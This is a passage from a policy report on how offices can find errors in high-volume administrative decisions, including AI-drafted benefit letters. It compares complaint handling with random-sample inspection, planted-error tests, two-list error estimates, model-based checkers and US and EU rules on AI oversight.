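Feinstein found that infractions that received a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. He also writes that hearings changed agency behaviour for 18.5% of infractions, which would be a larger effect if some would have ended anyway. His annual averages fit the larger effect better. Agencies committed 656 infractions a year, of which 239 continued into the next year, and hearings prevented another 47 from continuing. If those 47 were 18.5% of the infractions that received hearings, about 254 received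 one each year, which is plausible because committees hold around 300 critical hearings annually.

By the same figures, about 370 of the 656 would have disappeared without a hearing. An agency may have fixed those problems, or auditors and editors may have moved on to something else. Committees also choose their targets, and Feinstein finds they are more likely to hold hearings when a threat of new legislation is credible. Comparing similar infractions reduces the resulting bias but may not remove it.

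Hearings can change a process as well as a single decision. After faulty Firestone tyres caused more than 100 deaths, Congress required the road-safety agency to build a system for analysing accident claims by mid-2002. The agency delayed until legislators criticised its head at a hearing that year, then finished the first phase nine months later. But somebody had already identified that problem, as with every infraction in Feinstein's data, so his results do not show that Congress would notice thousands of wrong benefit letters that no inspector or journalist had reported.

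### What separates answered from unanswered complaints

These cases suggest four conditions that might help a complaint lead to a broad correction: organised complainants, a published finding, a binding ruling against the error, and a responder independent of whoever drafted the decision.

| Complaints | Organised complainants | Published finding | Binding ruling against the error | Independent responder | Main response |
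|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, first-level tribunal | Some | No | No | Yes | Corrected one case at a time |
| Robodebt, Federal Court and class action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Changed the process and corrected similar cases |
| MiDAS, lawsuits from 2015 | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Changed the process, then compensated past victims |
| Dutch benefits, courts before October 2019 | Few | Yes | No | Yes | Largely upheld the harsh repayments |
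| Dutch benefits, parliament in 2019–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Led to compensation for parents generally |

Independence and publication were not enough to ensure that errors were corrected. The Australian tribunal and the Dutch courts were both independent. The highest Dutch administrative court also published its rulings, but until October 2019 they supported the tax authority's practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a small shortfall. Those rulings made it harder for other parents to win, which shows that binding precedent can also spread an error.

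Organised complainants seem to matter partly because they can keep a case going after an office offers to settle. A legal aid group can bring another client's case, while a tenant usually has only her own. But the table covers only five well-known episodes, including three scandals that all eventually became public. It leaves out complaints that nobody ever answered, so it cannot show how often any condition leads an institution to act.

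Australia has since tried to create some of these conditions by law. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law and report systemic problems to ministers, and it can compel an agency to attend. It also has a senior panel whose guidance most members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou, who led the old tribunal when he assessed these reforms, thinks they would probably have led to action on Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledges that the department could still have avoided a panel ruling by settling, though the tribunal's president could have alerted ministers anyway.

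Agencies' habits may be slower to change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that only two had an agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal decisions. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department recalculated debts using a different method of dividing income between fortnights. In October the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law. Its interpretation may have been the better one, but it did not apply the tribunal's decision to other people's debts even though the decision was public.

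The quick withdrawals of some AI-drafted documents are the best evidence against this pessimistic picture. Officials acted on South Africa's draft AI policy and the MAHA report within a day of the news reports, and the two federal judges acted just as quickly once lawyers complained. None of these corrections required a binding precedent.

Robodebt also drew intense publicity in January 2017, but it continued for almost three more years. One difference is that anyone can confirm that a cited article does not exist, while the government could keep insisting that averaging was lawful until a court ruled. The government also had more to lose by correcting Robodebt. Withdrawing a draft policy is embarrassing, but ending Robodebt meant giving up promised savings and repaying hundreds of millions of dollars.

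The quick responses were also mostly narrow, since officials kept the MAHA report's claims and both judges kept their original results. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs went further by looking for similar errors in its other policy documents. A benefit office could likewise check its other cases after one tenant proves that its tool recorded her income as double the real amount, but it would have to pay every other tenant it found with the same error.

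## Random-sample review of high-volume decisions

In quality review, reviewers check a sample of decisions that other people made. An office can draw the sample at random, including decisions that nobody appealed, and compare them with the files. It can then find out that its drafting tool doubles incomes without waiting for a tenant to prove it. The US Social Security Administration has sampled decisions in various ways since the mid-1970s, according to *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Agencies designed this and the other American programmes described below before AI drafting.

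### The steps of a review programme

A review programme needs to define error before the review begins. Social Security checks whether a decision is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and consistent with policy. SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme, measures whether states pay the right people the right amount, so a letter that awards the correct sum but cites an invented regulation would not count as an error. Unemployment insurance partly covers this gap. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), states separately count refusals that were correct but relied on the wrong reason or section of the law.

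Each week, states randomly select some of the unemployment claims they paid. They also select claims they refused for three kinds of reason, which are too little past pay, the way the person left her job, and other grounds, such as not being available for work. Sampling refusals lets a state find people it wrongly refused, which sampling only payments would not. For the year to June 2025, the ten smallest states had to select at least 360 paid claims and the other states at least 480, or about seven and nine a week. Each state also had to select 150 refusals of each kind, or about three a week.

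An office has to draw its sample from a list of every decision. If a drafting tool sends letters through a separate system and those decisions are missing from the list, reviewers will never see them. The Labor Department guards against this by comparing the payments on each state's list with the total the state reports elsewhere.

Reviewers then check each file, preferably without knowing what the first official concluded. For a rent refusal, a reviewer would read the payslips and work out the tenant's income before opening the letter. If she starts with a letter that gives the income as $2,400, she may look for evidence of $2,400 and stop when she finds some. She should also avoid AI summaries from the tool that drafted the letter, since both could contain the same mistake. In unemployment insurance, the investigators are independent of the staff who decided the claim. The 2021 report by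 Ho and colleagues also recommends checking that reviewers apply the standard in roughly the same way.

Recording the cause of each error matters as much as recording the error. Unemployment investigators note whether the claimant, the employer or the agency was responsible for an overpayment, and what kind of issue it involved. The Labor Department's categories do not include drafting tools. An office that uses an AI drafting tool would need to add it as a possible cause and record which model and prompt produced the letter.

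The office also has to correct the errors. If reviewers check drafts before they go out, applicants don't receive the faulty letters, but they wait longer for a decision. Social Security reviews some cases before they are final and others afterwards. In some of the later reviews, it can still take corrective action within 60 days of the decision. Even after reviewers find an error, staff may not correct it on time. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs examined errors that reviewers had found in first-level benefit decisions (*The Office of Field Operations Did Not Adequately Oversee Quality Assurance Program*, 2021). Staff missed the department's 30-day deadline in an estimated 192 of 355 reviews that called for corrections (54%).

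Finally, the people who draft decisions need to hear what reviewers found. Ho and colleagues describe an agency that sent its error memos only to judges, so the staff attorneys who worked on the decisions learned nothing from them. An office with a drafting tool could repeat this mistake by sending memos only to the officials who sign the letters. Those officials might read the next draft more carefully, but the tool would keep making the error until someone changed its instructions.

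Feedback can also lead an agency to change its rules. Social Security discovered that some persistent errors came from ambiguities in its policy, and it issued clarifications. The 2021 report credits the clarifications with making decisions more accurate and consistent. Gerald Ray, who co-wrote the report, is a former senior official in Social Security's appeals office, so this is partly an insider's assessment.

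### Current error rates

Unemployment insurance had an improper payment rate of 14.9% in fiscal 2025, or about $5.6 billion (Miller, 2026, *Improper payments rose to $183B in 2025*). The rate adds overpayments to underpayments and comes from about 24,000 sampled cases a year (U.S. Department of Labor, *UI Payment Integrity*).

The 14.9% improper payment rate is a share of the money that states paid, so it leaves out people whom states wrongly refused. The Labor Department calculates separate error rates for refusals. An overseer who looked only at the improper payment rate could miss wrongful refusals, whereas one who relied on complaints could miss wrongful payments. If a state began refusing every doubtful claim, its improper payment rate would probably fall while more eligible people went without benefits.

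SNAP's national payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, the federal agriculture department announced in June (USDA 2026). It was 10.93% the year before, according to USDA (2025), which noted that the rate does not measure fraud. States at or above 6% must submit a plan for correcting the causes of their errors. New federal requirements also make states liable for rates above 6%, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025*. Nebraska, at 5.9%, was one of only ten states below 6%.

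APHSA (2026), an association of state human services agencies, warns that these rates are sensitive and can fluctuate significantly. The association has an interest in saying so, because the rates reflect badly on its members, but sampling theory supports the warning.

### How many decisions to read

The number of files an office needs depends on how precisely it wants to know its error rate. Suppose that a share p of all decisions is wrong, and that reviewers read n of them. The share of errors in the sample will differ from p by chance, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). In about 95% of samples, the difference will be less than 1.96 standard errors. If E is the largest difference the office is willing to accept, it can set E equal to 1.96 standard errors and solve for n:

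n = z² × p(1−p) / E²

If an office expects an error rate of 5% and wants to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence (z = 1.96), it needs a random sample of 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 files. To estimate it to within half a point, the office needs four times as many, about 7,300. The total number of decisions has little effect on the required sample size unless the sample is a large part of that total.

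The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans who were refused government benefits, seems to have used this formula. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), a statement for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the Board's assumptions. For appeals under its older procedure, the Board expected an error rate of 10% and wanted a monthly estimate within five percentage points. The formula gives 138 files, and the Board reads about 137. For newer appeals, the Board expected an error rate of 12.5%, for which the formula gives 168 files, and it reads about 164. A small adjustment for the Board's limited monthly output probably explains the differences.

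By the same formula, a state that reviews a sample of 480 unemployment claims and finds 15% of them wrong can estimate its error rate to within about three percentage points. A sample of 150 refusals with a 10% error rate has a margin of nearly five points. The Labor Department measures payment errors in dollars, so its margins differ somewhat.

States can't reasonably sample enough cases to measure their SNAP error rates as precisely as the 6% threshold requires. Suppose a state reviews 1,000 cases (an invented number) and its true error rate is 6.5%. If we treat the rate as a simple share of cases, the state will measure less than 6% about one year in four by chance. It would have to review about 217,000 cases to measure a 6% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

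Reviewers may find no errors in a sample even when some of the office's decisions contain them. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n sound decisions in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. An office that finds no fabricated citations in a sample of 2,000 letters can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of its letters, or 1,500 in a million, contain one that its reviewers would have recognised.

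Random samples often miss rare errors. If one decision in 10,000 contains a particular error, the chance that a sample of 2,000 includes at least one such decision is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. The office would need to read about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

These formulas measure only the errors that reviewers notice. In the invented office with 100,000 decisions, inspectors found errors in 3.5% of files and caught 70% of those present, so the true rate was 5%. That calculation assumed that they never mistook a sound decision for a wrong one. If they wrongly flag a share a of sound decisions and detect a share d of real errors, the observed rate q is p × d + (1−p) × a. The true rate is then:

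p = (q − a) / (d − a)

Suppose inspectors catch 70% of faulty decisions and flag 3.5% of the sample. The true error rate is 5% if they never flag a sound decision, but about 3.6% if they wrongly flag 1% of sound ones. Even a low rate of false flags matters because most decisions are sound.

An office can measure d by planting errors. Staff copy letters they have checked thoroughly, put a known mistake in each copy, and mix the copies into the reviewers' ordinary work. They might change an income, invent a judgment or delete the sentence that mentions a tenant's disability. The share of planted errors the reviewers report estimates d. Staff can also include thoroughly checked letters without planted errors to measure how often reviewers report errors that aren't there. The office has to keep the altered copies apart from real correspondence so that nobody receives one by accident.

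It should calculate d separately for each type of error. The figures below are invented and assume no false findings.

| Type of error | Found in 2,000 files | Share of planted errors found | Estimated number present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact about the applicant | 57 | 95% | 60 |
| Fabricated citation | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Omitted evidence | 30 | 30% | 100 |

The reviewers found nearly twice as many wrong facts as omissions, but omissions were the bigger problem. An office that looked only at the second column would focus on fixing wrong facts instead.

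Planted errors have to resemble real ones. A reviewer may easily spot an income of $24,000 a month and still miss $2,400 where the payslip shows $1,900. The office also needs to plant enough errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. If it plants 100 errors of one type and reviewers find 70, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. An observed error rate of 3.5% would then mean a true error rate between about 4.4% and 5.7%, before allowing for chance in the main sample.

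An office can also estimate reviewers' detection rates without planting errors. Two reviewers read the same files separately, and the office counts the errors each one finds and the errors they both find. Suppose one finds 70, the other finds 60, and 42 are the same. The first reviewer found 42 of the second's 60, so her detection rate is about 70%, and the files probably contain about 100 errors. This works only if the reviewers miss errors independently. If neither ever notices omissions, the estimate will leave omissions out and make both reviewers look better than they are.

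### What AI drafting changes

A drafting tool may make the same mistake in every file of a certain kind. The sampling formula still holds if the office draws each file at random from the whole list, but the overall error rate becomes a worse guide to the error rates within particular groups.

Suppose an office issues 100,000 decisions a year, of which 200 concern seasonal workers, and the tool miscalculates income for one in five of these workers. An ordinary sample of 2,000 decisions will contain about four seasonal workers, with a 45% chance of including none of the miscalculated cases. If the sample includes one, it will look like an isolated mistake. But if the office reads a separate sample of 30 seasonal workers' files, it can expect to find six errors, and the chance of finding none is about one in 1,500.

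In stratified sampling, the office divides decisions into types and draws a random sample from each. To get the overall error rate, it then has to weight each type's error rate by that type's share of all decisions. Suppose 200 of 100,000 decisions concern seasonal workers, and 20% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.002 × 20% + 0.998 × 5%, or 5.03%. The tool has given 40 seasonal workers the wrong decision, but their higher error rate adds only 0.03 percentage points to the office's published rate.

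Choosing the types is difficult because nobody knows in advance which cases the tool gets wrong. It is sensible to start with differences that change what the tool has to read, such as how often someone is paid, how many documents they submitted, whether the documents are handwritten, and whether the person used an interpreter. Reviewers can add a type whenever two or three errors look alike.

In the early 1980s, a Social Security programme called the Bellmon Review initially targeted judges who were particularly inclined to grant benefits. The programme led to litigation and a political reaction that ended it, according to the 2021 report by Ho and colleagues. Today, Social Security's appeals body can select cases by issue or facts, but not by the judge or office that decided them. Sampling one AI tool's drafts more heavily than another's should be less contentious, because a tool has no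 judicial independence to protect.

Each change to the model or its instructions can also introduce new errors, so an old error rate may no longer apply. An office that reads 2,000 files a year reads about 40 a week. If a new model makes a certain error in 2% of letters, the first week's sample has about a 55% chance of including it. Reading 150 letters from the first few days raises that chance to 95%. If the office reads 300 and finds no errors, then by the 3/n rule the rate of errors its reviewers can recognise is probably below 1%. The office could do this check before letting the new version draft letters for everyone.

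This depends on the office knowing when the tool has changed, but it may not know if a supplier updates the model remotely. As a simple precaution, the office could run the same 200 old files through the tool every week and compare the drafts. If the drafts suddenly differed, staff would know to take a fresh sample of real letters. Software that checks citations can look up every cited case in every letter, which leaves reviewers more time to find omissions and misread evidence.

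None of the error rates reported above separates AI-drafted decisions from others, and it is unclear whether any agency publishes such a figure. The closest comparison comes from the UK Home Office's asylum pilots, where decisions were of similar quality with and without an AI tool. But the tool summarised evidence rather than drafting decisions, and specialists withdrew the faulty summaries they found before officials could use them, so this result is a poor guide to the error rate of an office that sends out AI-drafted letters after a quick read.

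### The Veterans' Appeals experiment

An agency can sample decisions for years without improving them. The best evidence for this is *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019), which covers nearly 600,000 cases at the Board of Veterans' Appeals from 2003 to 2016. David Ames, a co-author, had been in charge of the Board's quality reviews.

Full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random sample of 5% to 10% of the Board judges' draft decisions. If an attorney found a legal error, she wrote the judge a memo so that he could correct the draft before the veteran received it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and to reduce remands, the cases a higher court sends back for the Board to reconsider.

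Random selection made the Board's review an unplanned experiment, because the reviewed drafts were on average like the others except for the review. If the attorneys were catching errors that mattered, veterans should have appealed reviewed decisions less often, or the court should have sent fewer of them back. Neither happened, and there were enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation.

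Comparing reviewed with unreviewed decisions would not detect benefits of review that reached both groups. Every judge knew that attorneys might review any draft, so judges may have been more careful with all of them. Judges could also have applied what they learned from a memo to later cases. But the comparison does show that reviewing a particular draft did little for the veteran concerned.

Ho and colleagues trace the failure to how the Board defined accuracy. For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho is a senior fellow. Reviewers must therefore have recorded errors in only 5% to 9% of the drafts they read. Even if judges corrected all of those, more than nine in ten reviewed drafts went out unchanged.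 Yet when veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

The Board had a reason to keep the number of recorded errors low, because it was measuring its own performance and the results affected its funding. Each error an attorney recorded could help one veteran but lowered the accuracy rate. Ames told SIEPR he increasingly suspected that "our work was not benefiting veterans".

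Counting only some errors was defensible. In 2002, GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* recommended that the Board include only certain deficiencies in its accuracy rate, and the Board's annual report that year described a test of whether an error would decide the outcome on appeal. That test is close to the idea of a material error, and it stops misspelt names from dominating the figures. But reviewers did not predict appeals well when they applied it, since the court sent back most of the appealed decisions they had passed.

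The court's remands are arguably a poor measure of error. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so the three-quarters figure cannot apply to all decisions. Board officials told GAO that the court has broad freedom to send cases back because the law does not define an adequate explanation. Many remands also come from settlements that no judge examines. But these problems do not explain why review made no difference, since the same court heard appeals from both reviewed and unreviewed decisions.

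### Measuring errors and reducing them

The Board has since changed its programme, but the underlying problem remains. Curda reports that the Board's attorneys look only for "undebatable" errors, and that they can tell a judge about one only if their chief and most of the attorneys agree. The judge may then ignore the advice. The Board did not monitor whether judges corrected the errors before the decisions went out. It had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

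In fiscal 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer procedure, an accuracy rate of 91.9%, just short of the Board's 92% goal. The sample measures the rate of undebatable errors quite precisely, with a margin of about 1.3 points. But the Board issued 23,529 such decisions that year. At the same error rate, about 1,900 contained an error, and correcting every error in the sample would have left about 1,760 of those decisions, more than nine in ten, uncorrected.

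A small sample can therefore reduce errors substantially only if it leads the agency to change how it makes the other decisions. That requires finding out why errors happen. From 2020 to 2022, unnecessarily sending a case back to the benefits office was the most common error under the newer procedure, making up 31% of the total. Board officials had some ideas about the cause but had not formally studied it, and in 2023 they and the benefits office set up a team to do so. Decisions on issues outside the Board's jurisdiction fell from about 20% of errors to 4% in a year, but officials did not know why, so they could not repeat whatever had worked.

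The Board's definition of error also covers little of what the court objects to. From 2019 to 2022, the court sent back at least part of more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of its reasons concerned the Board's explanation. A drafting tool might well reduce those remands by writing longer and more complete explanations. But reviewers would have to go back to the medical evidence to learn whether more veterans received the right benefits.

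Ho and Marcus argue in the opinion article *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve and Congress no meaningful measure of its performance. Attaching money to a measure creates an incentive, but not necessarily the right one. A state that has to pay when its SNAP error rate exceeds 6% has good reason both to fix its process and to classify doubtful cases as correct. An agency that adopts a drafting tool to save money may likewise be tempted to count doubtful drafts as correct when it reports the tool's accuracy. Publishing the exact criteria and having outsiders re-check some of the files that reviewers passed would make this harder to hide.

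Offices can also repeat the Board's accidental experiment deliberately. A benefit office could randomly select 5,000 AI-drafted letters, review them and correct any errors before sending them, then compare later appeals with those from 5,000 letters it did not review. If tenants won just as many appeals against the reviewed letters as against the others, the office would know that its reviewers were missing the errors that matter on appeal or that nobody was correcting the errors they found.

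## Using complaints and inspection together

An office that handles complaints and also inspects a random sample of its decisions can use each method to find out how much the other misses. It only needs to keep both sets of results in a form that someone can match case by case.

### Measuring what complaints miss

When inspectors find a wrong decision in a random sample, the office can look up whether the recipient complained. The share who complained is the coverage of complaints. In the invented office with 5,000 wrong decisions a year, inspectors find 70 of them. On average, 66 or 67 of those recipients will not have complained, one or two will have complained and lost, and about two will have complained and won. The office should look closely at the complaints its responder rejected, because its inspectors have since found that they were justified.

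Complaints corrected two of the 70 errors, which is too few to estimate a percentage precisely. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 10%. Even at 10%, complaints would leave nine in ten wrong decisions uncorrected, and the office could not have learned this from its complaint statistics.

The inspector general of the US health department has made a similar comparison for hospitals, in work unrelated to AI drafting. Reviewers had identified harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, and the inspector general asked the hospitals whether their own reporting systems had captured it. Of 266 events, 49% were missing and another 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Staff had not considered almost half of the missing events to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half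 of Patient Harm Events* adds that hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture. These alarms came from hospital systems rather than from patients, so we can infer little from the figures about how often tenants complain. But they show that an alarm system can miss half of the events it is meant to report, and that discovering this takes someone else's review of the same cases. The inspector general's 2012 figure for missing events was 86%, TechTarget reports, so hospitals could also tell that they had improved.

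### Estimating the total from two lists

The overlap between two reviewers' findings shows roughly how many errors both missed, and an office can compare complaints with inspection in the same way. If complaints find n₁ errors, inspection finds n₂, and m errors are in both lists, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Complaints should find about the same share of the errors that inspectors found (m/n₂) as of all errors (n₁/N). In the invented office, complaints find 150 errors, inspection finds 70, and about two are on both lists. The estimate is 150 × 70 / 2, or 5,250, close to the true 5,000.

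That is partly luck. The estimate would be 10,500 if one error were in both lists and 2,625 if four were. In about 12% of samples, no error would be in both lists, and the formula would produce no estimate.

Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, offer a better method. They had in mind places such as retirement communities, where some residents volunteer for a disease test and staff then test a random sample of everyone. Since the staff know what share of residents they sampled, they don't have to infer it from the overlap. For the benefit office, the formula becomes:

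N = n₁ + u / (s × d)

Here u is the number of errors that only the inspectors found, s is the share of decisions they sampled and d is their detection rate. The version by Lyles and colleagues assumes a test that makes no mistakes, so it has no d. With 68 such errors, a 2% sample and a 70% detection rate, the estimate is 150 + 68/0.014, or about 5,010. The table also includes Chapman's formula, an older correction for small samples.

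| Errors in both lists | Simple two-list estimate | Chapman's correction | Using the known sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,500 | 5,360 | 5,080 |
| 2 | 5,250 | 3,570 | 5,010 |
| 4 | 2,625 | 2,140 | 4,860 |

The last column is much steadier, but its margin of error is still about 1,150 either way because the inspectors found only 70 errors. Adding the complaints hardly narrows that margin when they cover 3% of errors. If they covered half, the margin would shrink by about 30%.

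The simple formula also underestimates the total when the same errors are easy for both methods to find. Suppose the 5,000 errors consist of 1,000 wrong incomes and 4,000 omissions. Complaints correct 120 of the wrong incomes but only 30 of the omissions. The inspectors' sample contains 20 wrong incomes, of which they recognise 19, and 80 omissions, of which they recognise 51. The expected overlap rises from 2.1 to about 2.7, and the estimate falls to about 3,900. Epidemiologists have the same problem when the doctors who record a disease in one database also report it to another, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources for this reason. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because inspectors still recognise some errors more easily than others. Using the known sampling rate avoids most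 of the bias if the office has measured d correctly, for example by planting errors. No version of the formula counts errors that neither method can detect, such as stated reasons that are not the real ones.

Lyles and colleagues draw their random sample after voluntary testing closes, so that it cannot affect who volunteers. An office would similarly have to inspect after the deadline for appeals, because a tenant has nothing to appeal once inspectors have corrected her letter. But waiting to correct an error could leave her without rent money for weeks. It would be better to correct urgent cases immediately and accept a rougher measure of coverage.

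### Searching for similar cases after a complaint

Complaints can also tell inspectors where to look. Suppose the tool has misread fortnightly payslips as weekly ones for 2,500 of the 4,000 tenants on fortnightly pay. One of the affected tenants appeals and proves the error. The office records the cause, lists the other tenants on fortnightly pay whose letters came from the same version of the tool, and has inspectors read 30 of those files at random. They will probably find about 19 errors, enough to justify checking all 4,000. Five in eight files in this group contain the error, compared with one error in every 29 files in the ordinary sample. If the 30 files had contained no errors, the fault would probably affect fewer than 10% of the group, and the office could decide whether to read more.

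South Africa's Department of Home Affairs chose a much wider search and asked an independent law firm to review all its recent policy documents. According to Briefly News, News24 had been unable to verify 102 of the 148 references in the department's white paper on immigration. The department also plans to add AI checks and declarations to its approval process for future documents.

The department's first findings suggest that somebody attached the reference list after the white paper was finished, since the text never cites it. A quicker start would be to search for other documents with uncited reference lists, which staff could do in an afternoon, and read those first. EWN's *Two independent law firms appointed to review Home Affairs policy documents* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the list and maintains that the main text is accurate. Checking references can't show whether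 the text's claims are accurate, so a reviewer would also have to compare them with evidence.

The process works in reverse when inspectors find a fault that nobody has complained about, because the office can then ask the people affected. It could write to every tenant on fortnightly pay: "Our letter gave your income as $2,400 a month. Is that right?" Many tenants could answer from memory, so the inspectors would have fewer files to open. This works for facts that people know about themselves, but it would not help with a legal judgment that the tool misread.

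### Where inspectors should look

Inspectors could save some work by skipping contested decisions, since somebody has already looked at those. The saving would be tiny in the invented office, where people contest only 400 of the 100,000 decisions, but larger where a tenth of recipients appeal. The office could still estimate its total errors if it knew how many uncontested decisions the inspectors sampled. But it would no longer find out whether its responder rejects sound complaints, so inspectors should re-check some of the rejected ones.

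Approvals are a better target for inspection, because complaints correct none of the errors in them. A larger sample of approvals would help to correct the imbalance. But inspectors should not read only approvals, or officials could avoid criticism by refusing doubtful claims.

Internal memos and case summaries need inspection most, since outsiders never see them. An inspector has to read the underlying file before the memo, then note what the memo left out. A minister may receive only 40 AI-drafted memos a year, too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but a second official could check ten of them in full. The office could also create a small fire alarm by sending each memo to the teams whose advice it summarises. If a memo listed only three of the four proposed ways to shorten a waiting list, the team that proposed the fourth would notice.

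### Machine inspection of every document

Software can read every letter, so s in the inspection formula rises to 1 and the result depends mostly on the detection rate, d. This rate should be high when the software can compare a statement with something outside the draft. It can look up each citation (GPT-5 found every nonexistent case in the Princeton tests), compare the income in a letter with the payroll record, and check that the letter uses this year's income limit.

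Omissions are much harder to detect because the software has to read the whole file and determine which facts mattered. A tenant's file may contain 60 facts that her letter rightly leaves out and one that it should have discussed. Software can test whether the stated reasons are consistent with the evidence, but not whether they were the official's actual reasons.

If the software wrongly flags 5% of the 95,000 sound letters, staff have 4,750 false alarms to clear. At ten minutes each, that takes about 790 hours, more than the 667 hours inspectors would need to read 2,000 files at 20 minutes each.

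A less visible risk is that the checker has the same blind spots as the drafter. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. They convert the average correlation between the models' errors (ρ) into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

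Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

Suppose an office uses one model to draft decisions and another to check them, and each is wrong on about 8% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.64% of questions, and the checker would be right on about 92% of the questions the drafter got wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of questions, and the checker is right on only about 40% of those the drafter got wrong. Buying the checker from another company may not help much, because Hossain and colleagues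 found almost the same correlation between leading models from different providers as between Google's Gemini models. Pairs of one leading and one small model shared far fewer errors, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of automated judge. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. None of these studies had models look for errors in official letters, and the correlations may partly reflect questions that are hard for everyone. Still, the difference between models and people is large enough to suggest that a human reader would catch some errors that another model would miss.

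The test closest to document review is more encouraging. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also acknowledges that the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output and that nobody can fully verify them. Even the mixed pair missed more than four in ten errors, so an office can't assume a letter is correct just because two models passed it.

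An office can use the random sample to test its own checker. If inspectors find 70 errors in 2,000 letters and the software flagged 20 of them, it caught about 29% of the errors the inspectors found. Because the drafting tool actually made these errors, they are a better test than planted ones for blind spots that the tool and the checker share. The inspectors need to finish reading before they see the flags, or they will tend to find what the software found.

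### What US federal policy requires

Two sets of rules already require some inspection and some way to complain. One is the US memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both this memo and its Biden-era predecessor to the same decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics. The new memo replaced several risk levels with one category, "high-impact" AI (ML Strategies, 2025).

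For high-impact uses, OMB requires federal agencies to test a tool before using it and monitor it afterwards, with periodic human review "where feasible". The monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system, which would include a supplier's update to a drafting model. Agencies must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and can use their existing appeals process for this. They had until April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any tool that doesn't meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, but the agency generally has to publish a summary of each waiver.

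A drafting tool counts as high-impact AI if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to government programmes. OMB presumes that this covers decisions on federal benefits and access to public housing. But under a footnote, AI can be part of such a process without being a principal basis for the decision. An official who reads a tenant's file, decides to refuse her and then asks a tool to write the letter could rely on that footnote. If the official instead signs whatever the tool produces, its output is surely a principal basis for the refusal, and under the memo, human oversight does not by itself take a tool out of the high-impact category.

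The agency itself judges whether its tool is high-impact. An official who concludes that a tool in one of the presumed categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary, so outsiders can at least dispute the claim. AI-drafted rules are not themselves a presumed category, though a rule can have binding effects. For drafting that is not high-impact, agencies need only adopt a general policy on generative AI with adequate safeguards under the memo. The memo does not apply to courts or state-run benefit offices.

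### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides the same work among more parties. Under Article 26, an office that uses a high-risk system must monitor how it operates and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. Article 72 requires the supplier to collect data on the system's performance. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a regulator that a system breaks the Act, and Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. A regulator might order changes to the tool after an Article 85 complaint, but the tenant would still have to challenge her refusal under national law.

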